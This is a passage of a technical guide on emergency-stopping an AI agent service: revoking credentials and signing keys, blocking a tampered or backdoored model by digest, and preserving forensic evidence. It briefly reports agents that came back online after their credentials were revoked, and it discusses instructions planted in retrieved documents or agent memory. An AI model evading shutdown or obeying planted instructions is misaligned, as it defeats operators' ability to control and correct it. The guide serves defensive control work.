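The worker can renew each of the three expiring credentials in the example. It uses a refresh token to get a new signed token, its account in the lending software to get a new database login, and its right to assume the role to get a new cloud session. The inventory of four credentials leaves out these three renewal rights, which matter just as much. The engineer should withdraw them first, because a thief who still has them can get new credentials after the company revokes the old ones.

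Receivers can also store decisions about permissions. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a customer-support agent whose access the system checks only at startup. After an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent can keep calling sensitive account functions based on the old decision.

Revoking credentials does not block a route that needs none. OpenAI learned this in July 2026, when its agents got back online after it had revoked their credentials.

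### A stolen signing key

The private key that signs tokens is more dangerous to lose than any token, because a thief can use it to make new tokens for any user, with any expiry time, without contacting the login server. LevelBlue, a security company, cites the Storm-0558 intrusion, in which attackers forged tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key. Microsoft disclosed in 2023 that the attackers had used the forged tokens to read the mail of about 25 organisations, including government agencies.

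In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST explains that attacks using a stolen signing key are much harder to detect because the forged tokens look legitimate. Revoking individual tokens doesn't help, since the thief can make more. The company has to replace the key and make every receiver reject the old one.

Routine key replacement is too slow in an emergency. According to *JWT Deep Dive*, an issuer normally leaves the old public key on its published list for at least the maximum lifetime of a token, so that nobody has to log in again. The thief's tokens also work during that period. The company should instead remove the old key at once, and all programs and staff whose tokens it signed then have to get new ones.

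Receivers keep their own copies of the list. Some fetch it only when they start or when a token names a key that isn't in their copy. A forged token names the old key, which is already in the copy, so the receiver doesn't fetch the new list. The engineer has to clear the copy or restart the receiver.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft report for NIST by Galluzzo and Regenscheid, addresses these weaknesses. According to Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, the draft suggests replacing signing keys automatically and providing a way to revoke specific tokens. The analysis compares the draft with Keycloak, a login server that many companies host themselves. In January 2026, automatic key replacement was still planned work for Keycloak. A company that runs its own login server should check whether its version does this and,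 if not, practise replacing the key by hand.

### How long a stolen credential keeps working

A stolen credential stops working when it expires or when its revocation takes effect, whichever comes first:

*remaining exposure = the smaller of (remaining lifetime, revocation delay)*

The revocation delay runs from when the engineer begins revoking a credential until the last receiver refuses it, including the time spent looking for the right person. Because a permanent key never expires, only this delay limits how long it remains usable. A signed token that nobody can revoke remains usable until it expires.

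The service remains exposed as long as any one credential works, so its exposure time is the longest of the credentials' exposure times. If the example company has made no preparations, the engineer needs 20 minutes to reach a database administrator, 30 minutes to reach someone with rights over the cloud account, and four hours to find the manager who has the login for the mail service. After a redesign, the stop machine can revoke all three credentials itself, and the signed token lasts five minutes instead of 60. The values in the table are for credentials that a thief copied just after they were issued.

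| Credential | Lifetime before | Delay before | Exposure before | Lifetime after | Delay after | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed token | 60 min | No revocation | 60 min | 5 min | No revocation | 5 min |
| Leased database login | 8 h | 20 min | 20 min | 1 h | 1 min | 1 min |
| Temporary cloud session | 12 h | 30 min | 30 min | 1 h | 3 min | 3 min |
| Permanent API key | Unlimited | 4 h | 4 h | Unlimited | 2 min | 2 min |
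| **Whole service** | | | **4 h** | | | **5 min** |

A thief with the mail key could send 4,800 emails in four hours at the worker's usual pace. After the redesign, the key works for two minutes, long enough to send 40.

The company should fix the mail key first, because improving only the other three credentials leaves the total exposure at four hours. Fixing the mail key alone reduces the exposure to 60 minutes, the limit set by the signed token. Shortening the token's lifetime to five minutes then reduces the exposure to 30 minutes, the limit set by the remaining delays for the database and the cloud account.

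Shortening the cloud session from 12 hours to one doesn't change the result, because revocation takes effect before either session would expire. The shorter session is still a worthwhile backup, because if revocation fails unnoticed, the thief has one hour instead of 12.

The calculation holds only if nobody can renew the credentials. If the login server keeps issuing tokens for ten minutes after the engineer starts, a thief could get a new one in the tenth minute and use it for five more, or 15 minutes in total. The formula also measures only time, and two minutes with a key that can send mail to customers may do more harm than an hour with one that can only look up stock levels.

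### Preparing for revocation

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that developers give each agent its own identity with its own keys or certificates. They also advise keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents running, and refusing any key not in the registry. In the example, the worker, the nightly job and the standby copy would each have an identity, and an engineer could revoke all three together if they shared a group.

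For each credential, the inventory should record:

- the issuer and every receiver;
- which other programs use it;
- what renews it, and what other credentials it can create;
- its lifetime;
- the command that revokes it, and who can run that command;
- the delay that the company measured when it last tried.

The agencies would replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when a job is finished. They would also require every permission an agent passes on to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The engineer could use that record to find which credentials came from a stolen one.

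Some outside services offer only permanent keys. For these services, the company can keep the key in a small program it runs to forward approved mail, and give the worker a short-lived credential for that program. An attacker who takes over the worker never sees the permanent key.

Several vendors sell gateways that work like this for many tools. In *Revocation and Kill Switch*, Civic promises that an agent loses access as soon as somebody revokes it, but only for calls through Civic's gateway. The outside service's own permission remains until the customer cancels it there. Civic also keeps the revocation function out of the agents' reach, as the example company does with its stop machine.

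It also helps if a copied credential is useless elsewhere. Some services accept a key only from listed network addresses. Microsoft can tie tokens to a device to keep attackers from using stolen refresh tokens to get access tokens, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Neither measure helps against an attacker who is still working from the company's machine, so the engineer has to revoke the credential anyway.

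### Revocation signals and their cost

A newer approach lets the issuer tell receivers about a revocation as it happens. In the older OAuth methods, the receiver has to ask or the program has to report its own token (Insinuator, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID*, 2026). The OpenID Foundation, which publishes login standards, approved the final version of the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) in September 2025 (Tulshibagwale, 2025). *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages, including one for a revoked session and one for a changed credential. The messages are meant for "human or robotic users", so the standard can cover agents.

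A product can support CAEP and still not help in an emergency stop. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft on making products work together, requires support for only one of three uses: revoked sessions, changed credentials, or devices that no longer meet a company's rules. A product that handles only the last would comply. The issuer can send messages at once, or the receiver can collect them at intervals, which adds delay. The draft also requires a way to test the connection. The company should use it regularly, because a broken connection and a day without revocations both produce no messages.

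Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, uses signals based on CAEP. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the signals for software identities work only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to its cloud data, and not for the identities that Azure manages on a customer's behalf, so they would not protect the example's order system.

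Where signals work, Microsoft issues tokens that last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security, because events now end access. Office 365 for IT Pros cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. By the exposure formula, a stolen 28-hour token works for at most 15 minutes if the signal arrives within Microsoft's stated limit. If the signal never arrives, the token may work for more than a day, while an ordinary token would expire within 90 minutes.

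Short token lifetimes make the service depend more on the login server. With five-minute tokens, the example's worker needs 288 a day instead of 24, and it loses access to the order system whenever the login server is down for more than five minutes. Checking every request with the issuer would make even a brief outage noticeable. The example company can accept five-minute tokens because its staff can handle orders by hand during an outage. A hospital or a factory might prefer longer-lived tokens with a revocation signal, but would then have to monitor that signal as carefully as the service itself.

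## How is a model blocked from being loaded again?

After the stop, the model files still exist in the registry, on the machines that ran them and perhaps in a backup. To keep anyone from loading them again, the company has to identify the exact files to refuse and put a check everywhere a machine can get them.

### Tags and digests

Engineers usually refer to a model by a name and a tag, such as `order-model:stable`. A tag is a label in the registry that people with write access can move to other files. A digest always identifies the same content. Kubernetes' *Images* explains this for container images, the packages from which Kubernetes starts programs.

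Blocking the tag can therefore fail in two ways. If somebody has given the tampered files a second tag, such as `order-model:test`, they still load under that name. If the company repairs the model and moves `stable` to the clean files, the block stops the repaired model from loading. Deleting the tag doesn't help much either, because a registry usually keeps the files and still serves them to anyone who requests them by digest.

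A large model consists of several files, so its digest takes three steps. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the procedure:

1. Compute a cryptographic hash of each file.
2. List the files and their hashes in a manifest, in a fixed order and format.
3. Hash the manifest. The result is the model digest.

For the example company's model, with the hashes shortened, this might give:

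| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| `config.json` | `a41c…` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `09be…` |
| `weights-1-of-2` | `d27f…` |
| `weights-2-of-2` | `51e8…` |
| **The manifest itself (model digest)** | **`7c1e…`** |

Changing one byte of `weights-2-of-2` changes that file's hash, and therefore the manifest and the model digest. The manifest also shows which file changed, and a computer can hash several files at once. A single hash of the joined files would be less reliable, because it would depend on their order and would stay the same if somebody moved the end of one file to the start of the next.

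Even a trivial change, such as adding a space to `config.json`, produces a new model digest for the same weights, so a list of forbidden digests should also contain the hashes of the individual weight files. Packaging the same files as a container image produces another digest, because the image has its own manifest. The company should record every digest its tools produce for a model.

The inference server's container image also has a digest, but it often covers only the program. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that on Kubernetes the weights are usually kept outside the image, and a helper program downloads them whenever a Pod starts. If somebody replaces the weights in storage, the image digest stays the same and every check on it still passes. Blocking the image digest would stop the company from using that version of the server with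 any model, but another version could still load the tampered weights.

### Where to enforce the block

| Place | How it blocks the model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Refuses the download | Copies that machines have already downloaded |
| Admission control | Refuses a new Pod | Running Pods, programs started without Kubernetes, files fetched after the check |
| Loader in the inference server | Refuses files with the wrong hash | Models already in memory, inference programs without the check |
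| Machine cache | Has no copy left to load | Other machines, a new download |
| Shared storage | Refuses to let machines read the files | Copies that somebody made earlier |

If a registry has no list of forbidden digests, the company can move the model's files to an area that the machines have no permission to read.

This does not affect copies in the machines' caches. If a Pod names an image by its digest, Kubernetes by default skips the download when the machine already has the image. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server with a 140 GB model package in its cache answered its first request after about 12 seconds, while downloading the same files from object storage took about 40 minutes. The tests used a tiny model padded with random data, so a real model would need more time to load into the GPU.

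Setting the Pod's pull policy to `Always` makes the machine contact the registry at every start. Withdrawing the registry password is not a substitute for this setting. Since version 1.35, Kubernetes checks by default whether a Pod may use a cached image, but it accepts a password that worked for an earlier download without contacting the registry again.

Admission control runs before a Pod starts, so it can work only if the Pod's description identifies the files that will be delivered. KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, delivers models in four ways, and Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, compared them. In two of them, the model is packaged as a container image that Kubernetes' own software fetches, so admission control can tie the request to the delivered files. In the other two, a helper program downloads the model after the check, and somebody could change the files in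 between.

Replicas that are already running keep the model in memory until somebody stops them. If a container crashes and restarts inside an existing Pod, neither admission control nor the helper program runs again, so the server reads the files on disk without a new check.

CoSAI recommends checking a model immediately before it is loaded from disk into memory. A check in the loader works wherever the files came from, including a cache or shared storage. It also adds little time if the program computes the hashes during the download. Kliukovkin found that hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time of a 140 GB model, while a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

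In July 2026, Kliukovkin's proposal to add such a check to KServe's download program was still under review. The example company can write a short start script that compares the hashes and starts the inference server only if they match. The server should have read-only access to the files, and no other container should be able to write to them. Otherwise, somebody could change the files between the check and the load.

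**Shared storage.** A replica that reads its model from a shared folder never contacts the registry, so the storage team has to revoke the service's read access to the files, including access for the nightly job and the standby cluster.

### When the admission checker is down

Kubernetes usually sends the request to a separate checking program. If that program crashes or becomes unreachable, the `failurePolicy` setting determines whether the request is rejected (`Fail`) or let through (`Ignore`). KEDA registers the checks on its own settings with `Ignore` by default, according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*. If the company copied that setting for its model check, the blocked model could load whenever the checker was down. Kubernetes' built-in ImagePolicyWebhook controls this with a different setting, `defaultAllow`, according to GoLinuxCloud's *Allow Trusted Images with ImagePolicyWebhook*,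 so an engineer who reviews only `failurePolicy` would miss it.

`Fail` is right for blocking a model, but it can cause an outage if the check covers too much. iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay* recreates an incident at the software company Jetstack, where an automatic repair took down the machines running a checker. Kubernetes then rejected every change to the cluster, including those needed to recover. Setting a replica count to zero is also a change, so a checker like this could block the emergency stop.

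The example company should therefore check Pods only when they are created or given a new image, and only in the parts of the cluster that may run models. Running several copies of the checker makes an outage less likely. The copies should be on separate machines with separate power supplies, because copies that share either can fail together, according to Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed*.

### Forbidden and permitted digests

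A list of forbidden digests is easy to start, since the company adds one entry and everything else keeps working. But converting, compressing or fine-tuning the model produces files whose digests are not on the list, and these files may still contain the backdoor.

Compression, also called quantization, stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied one small model whose publisher offered 23 compressed versions. The company could list the digests of those 23, but it couldn't predict the digests of versions that others might make. When Liu and Tsai compressed one model with the same program and settings on an Apple computer and a Linux machine, the files differed in three of four formats.

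The difference comes from rounding. On one machine, the program multiplies and adds in a single step and rounds once, while on the other it rounds twice. This can change how the program scales a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores. The effect on the model's behaviour can be negligible. For one format, Liu and Tsai found no clear difference in how well versions made with and without the single-step arithmetic predicted text. Repeating the compression with the same program on the same machine gave identical files every time, so the company can at least record the digests of its own compressed copies.

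A list of permitted digests blocks every model that nobody has approved, including derivatives the company has never heard of. Somebody has to test each new version and add its digest to the list. This takes little time for the example company, which changes its model a few times a year. A research group that saves a new checkpoint every hour would have to automate the approval, and the automatic test might miss a backdoor.

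A permitted list also fits the rules on who can stop the service and who can restart it. The on-call engineer blocks a model by removing its digest from the list, so the emergency account needs permission to remove entries but not to add them. Adding a digest back requires the same two people who approve a restart.

The list can still let the wrong model through. If somebody inserted the backdoor before version 2.0 and the company removes only version 2.1, version 2.0 remains permitted. The engineer should remove every version that might share the problem. It helps to approve an unrelated model beforehand, so that the company has a replacement to load.

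An adapter is a small file of extra weights that an inference server applies to an existing model. Adapters need their own entries because they can change the model's behaviour without changing the digest of the approved files. The company should also switch off any function that loads adapters while the server is running.

The example company is better off using the permitted list in its registry, admission control and loader. A forbidden list is still useful for searching laptops and backups, where nobody can approve every file in advance.

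### Model signing and records of origin

Instead of listing every digest, a company can accept any model that a trusted party has signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for this. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed the model and whether its files have changed.

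A signature can't replace the block, because it remains valid after the company discovers the model is harmful. Kliukovkin warns that an attacker who controls the storage could also supply an older model with a valid signature. The company should therefore check the signature when it approves a model and compare the digest at every load.

CoSAI also recommends signed records of how a model was made and from which inputs. If every derivative had one, the company could find those made from a blocked model by searching the records for its digest. CoSAI advises anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a model to sign the result again. That signature proves who made the compressed copy, but as Liu and Tsai point out, the maker could have added a backdoor before signing. To rule this out, somebody would have to compress the original again and get the same files.

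Few publishers provide enough information to recreate their compressed models exactly. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face in August 2026, and none recorded the build environment, such as the compiler settings. The missing details are often minor. For four collections by one publisher, Liu and Tsai supplied two such details themselves and then recreated seven of eight files exactly. For its own compressed copies, the example company can record the original's digest, the program version and settings, any calibration data and the digest of the result.

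Signing has spread slowly. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the format, has tested automatic signing at upload with Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. But in June 2026, Red Hat engineers Ayushi and Sharma wrote in *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* that AI models "almost never" get signed and verified. They listed compressed models and models with merged adapters among the cases where verification still breaks.

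The tools for enforcing signatures are also immature. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a program that checks a model's signature before a Pod starts, but only if the Pod is created with a particular label. Someone who forgets the label bypasses the check, unless another rule rejects Pods without it. Red Hat's version was still a preview release in August 2026, according to Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026).

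### Finding copies and derivatives

The registry's download log is a good place to start looking for copies, because it shows which machines and accounts fetched the files. The company then searches those machines, the shared storage, the backups and the standby cluster. Hashing every large file would take days, so the search program can hash only files that are the same size as the model's files. An archive or container image that contains a copy has a different size and hash, so the program has to unpack it or look up the package's own digest.

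Even a careful search can miss a copy, as OpenAI's did with the checkpoint that turned up on 29 July.

Derivatives of a blocked model are harder to find because their hashes differ from the original's. On Hugging Face, publishers can name the original in a `base_model` tag. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used these tags to trace 419 fine-tuned derivatives of models that a security scanner had flagged, for example because their file format can run hidden code when a program loads them. There may be more, since publishers can leave the tag out. Inside the company, the logs of training and compression jobs are more useful because they show which jobs read the blocked files and where those jobs wrote their results.

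Nguyen and colleagues also found that public warnings do not keep people from using a model. Of the 16,977 flagged models, 3,757 appeared in the code of at least one open-source project, and none of the recurring code patterns checked the model's origin. A mention in code does not prove that anybody ran the model, but it suggests that an email warning would not be enough to keep the example company's staff from loading a blocked model.

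If the records are missing, researchers can compare the models' weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) proposes a score for whether one language model descends from another, based on patterns that training leaves in the weights. Some of these patterns also appear in independently trained models, so the method has to separate them from the patterns specific to one model. Developers can also build a hidden signal, called a watermark, into the weights, but a review cited in the same paper found no watermark that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning, which removes part of a model. These methods can help an investigator decide which models to examine, but they are too uncertain to use for automatic decisions about which models may load.

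### Quarantine instead of deletion

Once the company has found the copies, it should keep one complete set of the files and delete the rest. Without that set, nobody could compare the altered weights with the originals, test for a backdoor, or check whether a suspicious model found later is a derivative. Deletion also gives little protection if the search missed a copy.

As OpenAI did with its research model in July, the company should move the files into restricted storage that no inference server, training job or scheduled job can read. A responder copies the files there, confirms that the digest matches, encrypts them and makes them read-only. Two people hold the keys, and a log records each access. The responder removes the copies from the registry, the caches and the shared storage only after these steps are complete. Staff should not open the files with ordinary model software, because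 some formats can run code when loaded.

### Blocking one digest in the example deployment

Suppose the example company discovers that somebody altered its model, so it blocks the digest `7c1e…`. The company packages its models as container images, so admission control can check which image a Pod requests. For each control, the table shows what would happen if it were the only one in use and somebody tried to load the blocked model.

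| Attempt | Registry block | Forbidden list at admission | Permitted list at admission | Permitted list in the loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Pod asks for `order-model:stable` on a machine without a copy | Refused | Loads | Refused | Refused |
| New Pod asks for `7c1e…` on a machine with a cached copy | Loads | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Somebody starts the inference server directly on that machine | Loads | Loads | Loads | Refused |
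| New Pod asks for a compressed copy with its own digest | Loads | Loads | Refused | Refused |

The tag gets past the forbidden list because the Pod's description contains no digest to compare. The checker could look up the tag in the registry, but somebody could move the tag before the download starts. A permitted list avoids this problem if the checker refuses every request without a digest. Engineers can still type tags if another program replaces each tag with its digest before the check.

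A machine with a cached copy of the image can still run it after the registry blocks it, because the machine never contacts the registry. Admission control refuses a new Pod, but it doesn't stop a program that somebody starts without Kubernetes. The company therefore has to delete the image from every machine's cache.

The compressed copy gets past the registry block and the forbidden list because its digest is new. If the company found this copy and added its digest to the list, a colleague could still compress the model in another format and load it again.

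The loader blocks all four attempts, but only if the person uses the company's own inference server. Somebody with full control of a machine could install a different server that lacks the check, so the company also needs the other controls. None of these controls covers a copy on an engineer's laptop, which the company can find only by searching the laptop or asking the engineer.

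## How is evidence kept when the service is stopped in a hurry?

Deleting the example worker's Pod with a one-second grace period stops the agent quickly, but it also deletes the worker's memory, temporary files and local log files. Responders may need these to learn why the agent began mailing customers and whether the incident has ended. For example, if the worker started a sub-agent on another machine a minute before the Pod was deleted, the only record of that might be in the worker's memory.

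A machine with no network access and no valid credentials can do much less harm while somebody copies its memory, so responders can isolate it first and shut it down after they have collected the evidence. This order reduces the conflict between two pieces of published advice. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) tells administrators not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting evidence, but also to cut off outside influence on it before they start. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) warns that delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems.

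### What disappears first

Brezinski and Killalea recommend collecting the shortest-lived evidence first, and call this sequence the order of volatility. For the example deployment, it looks roughly like this:

| Evidence | What it can show | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the worker and the replicas | The task in progress, sub-agents, programs that were never on disk | When the process ends |
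| Open connections | Which systems the worker was using | When they close, or when an engineer deletes the tracking entries |
| The container's temporary files | Downloaded documents, scripts that the agent wrote | When Kubernetes deletes the Pod |
| Queued tasks | What the agent would have done next, and who asked for it | When a worker finishes them or they expire |
| Logs on the machine | Recent calls and errors | When Kubernetes deletes the Pod, or newer entries replace them |
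| The machine's disk | Model files, programs that an attacker left behind | When somebody reinstalls the machine |
| Logs on the collector and at the receiving systems | The history of the agent's actions | At the end of the retention period |
| Registry and Git records | Who changed the model or the configuration | Often only after months or years |

Some steps of the stop path destroy evidence that the engineer could have saved in a second. For example, the network quarantine deletes the tracked connections, so the engineer should first save the output of `conntrack -L`, which lists them. Brezinski and Killalea warn that cutting the network can also trigger "deadman switches", programs that wipe evidence when they lose their connection.

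### Records particular to an AI service

Ordinary server logs would show that the worker sent an email at 14:26, but not why. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man therefore advises operators to log prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and model outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) adds to this list what the software did between the model's output and the action, such as how it interpreted the output, whether it retried and which safety checks it applied.

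| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and its version | What was the model told to do? |
| Retrieved documents | Did one of them contain a planted instruction? |
| Model output before the software interprets it | Did the model request this action, or did the software misread its reply? |
| Tool calls with their arguments and results, and any human approval | What did the agent do, and what data did it receive? |
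| Model digest, adapters and inference server version | Which model produced the output? |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Can somebody repeat the run? |
| Agent memory before and after the task | Did an earlier task influence this one? |

The centre suggests logging the identifiers or paths of retrieved documents. If somebody edits or deletes a document later, its path no longer leads to the text the model read, so the company should also keep a copy or at least a hash. Responders also have to save the agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one task to the next, and then clear it, because a planted instruction stored there would affect the agent again after a restart.

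The logs of receiving systems can also record the wrong party. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, points out that an agent working under an employee's login appears in those logs as the employee. The example worker avoids this problem because it has its own credentials.

### Why rerunning the prompt may not help

Giving the model the same prompt again may not reproduce what it did. The model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so a second run can differ unless the investigator has the original random seed. The data around the model has usually changed too, and if the customer database or the agent's memory is different, the model receives a different prompt.

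Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero does not fully solve the problem. The model then always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores can vary slightly. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. The order can depend on the type and number of GPUs and on how many requests the server processes together in a batch. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines, who think services give different answers mainly because the load, and therefore the batch size, varies.

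Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In one example, the most probable next word was "know" on one run (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" on another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"), and the two answers diverged from that word on. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps, the standard deviation across the 12 combinations was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a set of maths problems and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. For an ordinary model of similar size, it was less than 2 points and about 211 tokens. Calculating with 32-bit numbers, which takes more memory, removed nearly all of the variation.

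A difference can also appear at one batch size and not at others. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which a batch of eight identical prompts gave an answer that differed from the original starting at the 58th token, while batches of 32 and 128 matched it. The test used a single prompt, so it shows that batch size can matter but not how often. In an agent, one different token can turn an order look-up into another tool call.

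The test used vLLM, a common inference server. vLLM's *Batch invariance* describes an optional mode, available on many recent GPUs, that keeps batch size from affecting the result. The example company would have to measure how much this mode slows the service and then use it in normal operation, because if an investigator switched it on only for the reruns, they would match each other but not necessarily the original run.

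A rerun should use an isolated machine and the recorded tool results, because live tools could send the emails again. Good behaviour in a few reruns is still weak evidence that there is no fault. If a fault appears in one run out of 50, ten reruns have an 82% chance of all looking normal.

### Capturing a running service

| Technique | Time | What it keeps | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workload and leave it running | Seconds | Everything, while the program runs | The program can delete its own traces, and old connections may survive |
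| Pause it | About a second | Memory at that moment | A health check or a reboot can end the process |
| Checkpoint the container | Seconds for a small program, minutes for a large model | Memory and changed files, as an archive | The program continues afterwards, and the copy can fail |
| Take a disk snapshot | Often minutes | Files on the disk | No memory |
| Rely on logs stored elsewhere | None | Everything sent before the stop | Nothing that the company did not record |

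In Kubernetes, setting the replica count to zero deletes the Pod that the investigator wants to keep. The engineer can prevent this by first changing the Pod's label so that the Deployment no longer manages it. Kubernetes then starts a replacement, and deletes it when the engineer sets the count to zero. The engineer should relabel the Pod only inside the quarantine, where the replacement cannot reach any tools. Later commands that select workers by their usual label will miss the relabelled Pod, so somebody has to write down its name and delete it at the end.

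A paused process stays in memory but does nothing. Kubernetes has no command to pause a process, so the engineer uses the container software on the machine. If the worker has a health check, pausing the worker makes the check fail, and by default Kubernetes kills and restarts the container after about 30 seconds. The company should test in advance how pausing and the health check interact.

A checkpoint writes a running container's memory and changed files to an archive, which an investigator can later restore elsewhere. Kubernetes' *KEP-2008* describes this function, which the kubelet provides on each machine. It has been enabled by default since Kubernetes 1.30, according to CRIU, the project behind the underlying tool. The design is meant to keep an attacker from noticing the copy. The container keeps running afterwards, so an agent that has not been quarantined would resume sending mail.

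The archive is as large as the container's memory and changed files combined, and it stays on the same machine until somebody moves it, so several large archives can fill the disk. The function copies one container at a time, so the others in the Pod keep changing. The archive may contain the worker's credentials, and restoring it starts the agent again. The company should therefore revoke the credentials first and restore the archive only on a machine without network access.

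Operators should take a snapshot of the machine's disk before deleting the Pod, because the container's temporary files are usually on that disk. Brezinski and Killalea advise investigators to work on a second copy and leave the first untouched, since opening a file can change its recorded access time.

### GPU memory

The operating system can read an ordinary program's memory, but a GPU has its own memory and processors, which the manufacturer's driver controls. The GPU runs many calculations at once, and outside software cannot read some of its internal state. Older checkpoint tools got around this by recording all the instructions a program sent to the GPU and replaying them later, but the constant recording slowed the program down.

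*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) uses newer functions in the driver instead. The driver blocks new GPU work, waits for current work to finish and copies the GPU's memory into the machine's main memory. CRIU then saves everything as it would for an ordinary program. This works on NVIDIA and AMD hardware, although the Kubernetes design document still lists only AMD's GPUs as supported.

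A checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in training, which occupied 54 GB of GPU memory, took 77 seconds on a machine with an H100 GPU and 146 seconds on one with an older A100. The second time exceeds the kubelet's default limit of two minutes, so a company that used the A100 setup without raising the limit could end up with no archive. Restoring an NVIDIA checkpoint requires the same type and number of GPUs. In February 2025, NVIDIA's tool could not yet handle programs that use NCCL, a library that many large models need to exchange data between GPUs.

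For most incidents, copying GPU memory isn't worth the wait. On an inference server, that memory mainly holds the weights, which the company also has in its registry, and intermediate results from recent prompts. A log can store those prompts in readable form. The copy is useful when someone suspects that the loaded weights differ from the files on disk.

### Collecting evidence before the emergency

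Even a perfect copy of the worker's memory shows mostly its last moments, while the first harmful action may have happened hours earlier. The service therefore has to send most evidence elsewhere continuously, before anyone knows about a problem. NIST recommends constantly transferring log data to a small number of log servers. Hugging Face could reconstruct its July intrusion in hours because it had a log of the attacker's actions, and OpenAI could read its agents' messages after the early July rebuild because some record of them had survived.

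In the example, the gateway should record prompts and outputs. A small program between the worker and its tools should record the calls, because an attacker who controls the worker could leave entries out of the worker's own log. If the logs leave the machine once a minute, a sudden stop can lose the records of 20 calls. The program should instead send one record off the machine before each call and another when the result arrives. A call with no second record then goes on the responders' list of uncertain actions.

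The company also has to decide what the worker may do while the log collector is down. It could let the worker look up orders but not send mail, because the mail would go unrecorded and nobody could take it back.

Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. The worker makes 28,800 calls a day. If each record takes 50 kilobytes, the company needs 1.44 GB a day, or about 130 GB for 90 days. Keeping records for only 30 days could be too short, since OpenAI's agents left their first message 54 days before OpenAI opened its first security incident.

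### Keeping evidence reliable and private

The collector should save its entries to write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Some products let an administrator override this, so the company should choose a setting that nobody can override. Write-once storage also preserves any false entries, which is another reason to compare the agent's records with those of the receiving systems.

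Brezinski and Killalea suggest that responders hash each file they collect by hand and sign the hash. Anyone can later check whether the file has changed, provided the hash is stored separately. They also advise against trusting programs on the affected machine, because an attacker may have altered them. The example company can keep its collection tools on read-only media beside the stop machine.

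Responders use recorded times to decide whether the stop worked, so a wrong clock can mislead them. Suppose the engineer stops the worker at 14:32:00 and the mail service records another mail at 14:32:20. If the mail service's clock is 40 seconds fast, the mail went out at 14:31:40, before the stop. Brezinski and Killalea tell responders to note how far each clock differs from universal time (UTC).

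They also want a record of who collected each item, who has held or examined it since, and when it changed hands. NIST notes that responders might not follow such formal procedures for every incident, since most malware incidents, for example, don't lead to prosecution. A simple access log is still worth keeping because the evidence may later matter in a dispute with a customer.

Prompts often contain names, addresses and complaints. Where full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man's centre suggests keeping either a hash with the time, user and model, or a redacted text. A hash can confirm that two prompts are identical, but an investigator cannot find a planted instruction in it. Redaction may remove the address the agent sent the data to. The example company could keep the full text encrypted for 90 days, readable only with two people's approval, and keep a redacted version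 for longer.

Write-once storage can also conflict with a customer's request to delete personal data. If the company encrypts each customer's records with a separate key, it can make those records unreadable by destroying the key. An attacker could destroy evidence the same way, so the company should keep the keys out of reach of the service and its administrators.

### When to give up evidence

If the service is still causing harm, or nobody can rule this out, the engineer should use the fastest reliable stop and accept the loss of evidence. If checks have confirmed that the harm has ended, responders can collect evidence, starting with the most volatile, within a time limit the company set in advance. When two stops are equally fast and reliable, the engineer should pick the one that preserves more evidence.

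The on-call engineer does not need approval to sacrifice evidence when stopping the service. But NIST advises responders to consult the legal department before leaving an attacker active to learn more.

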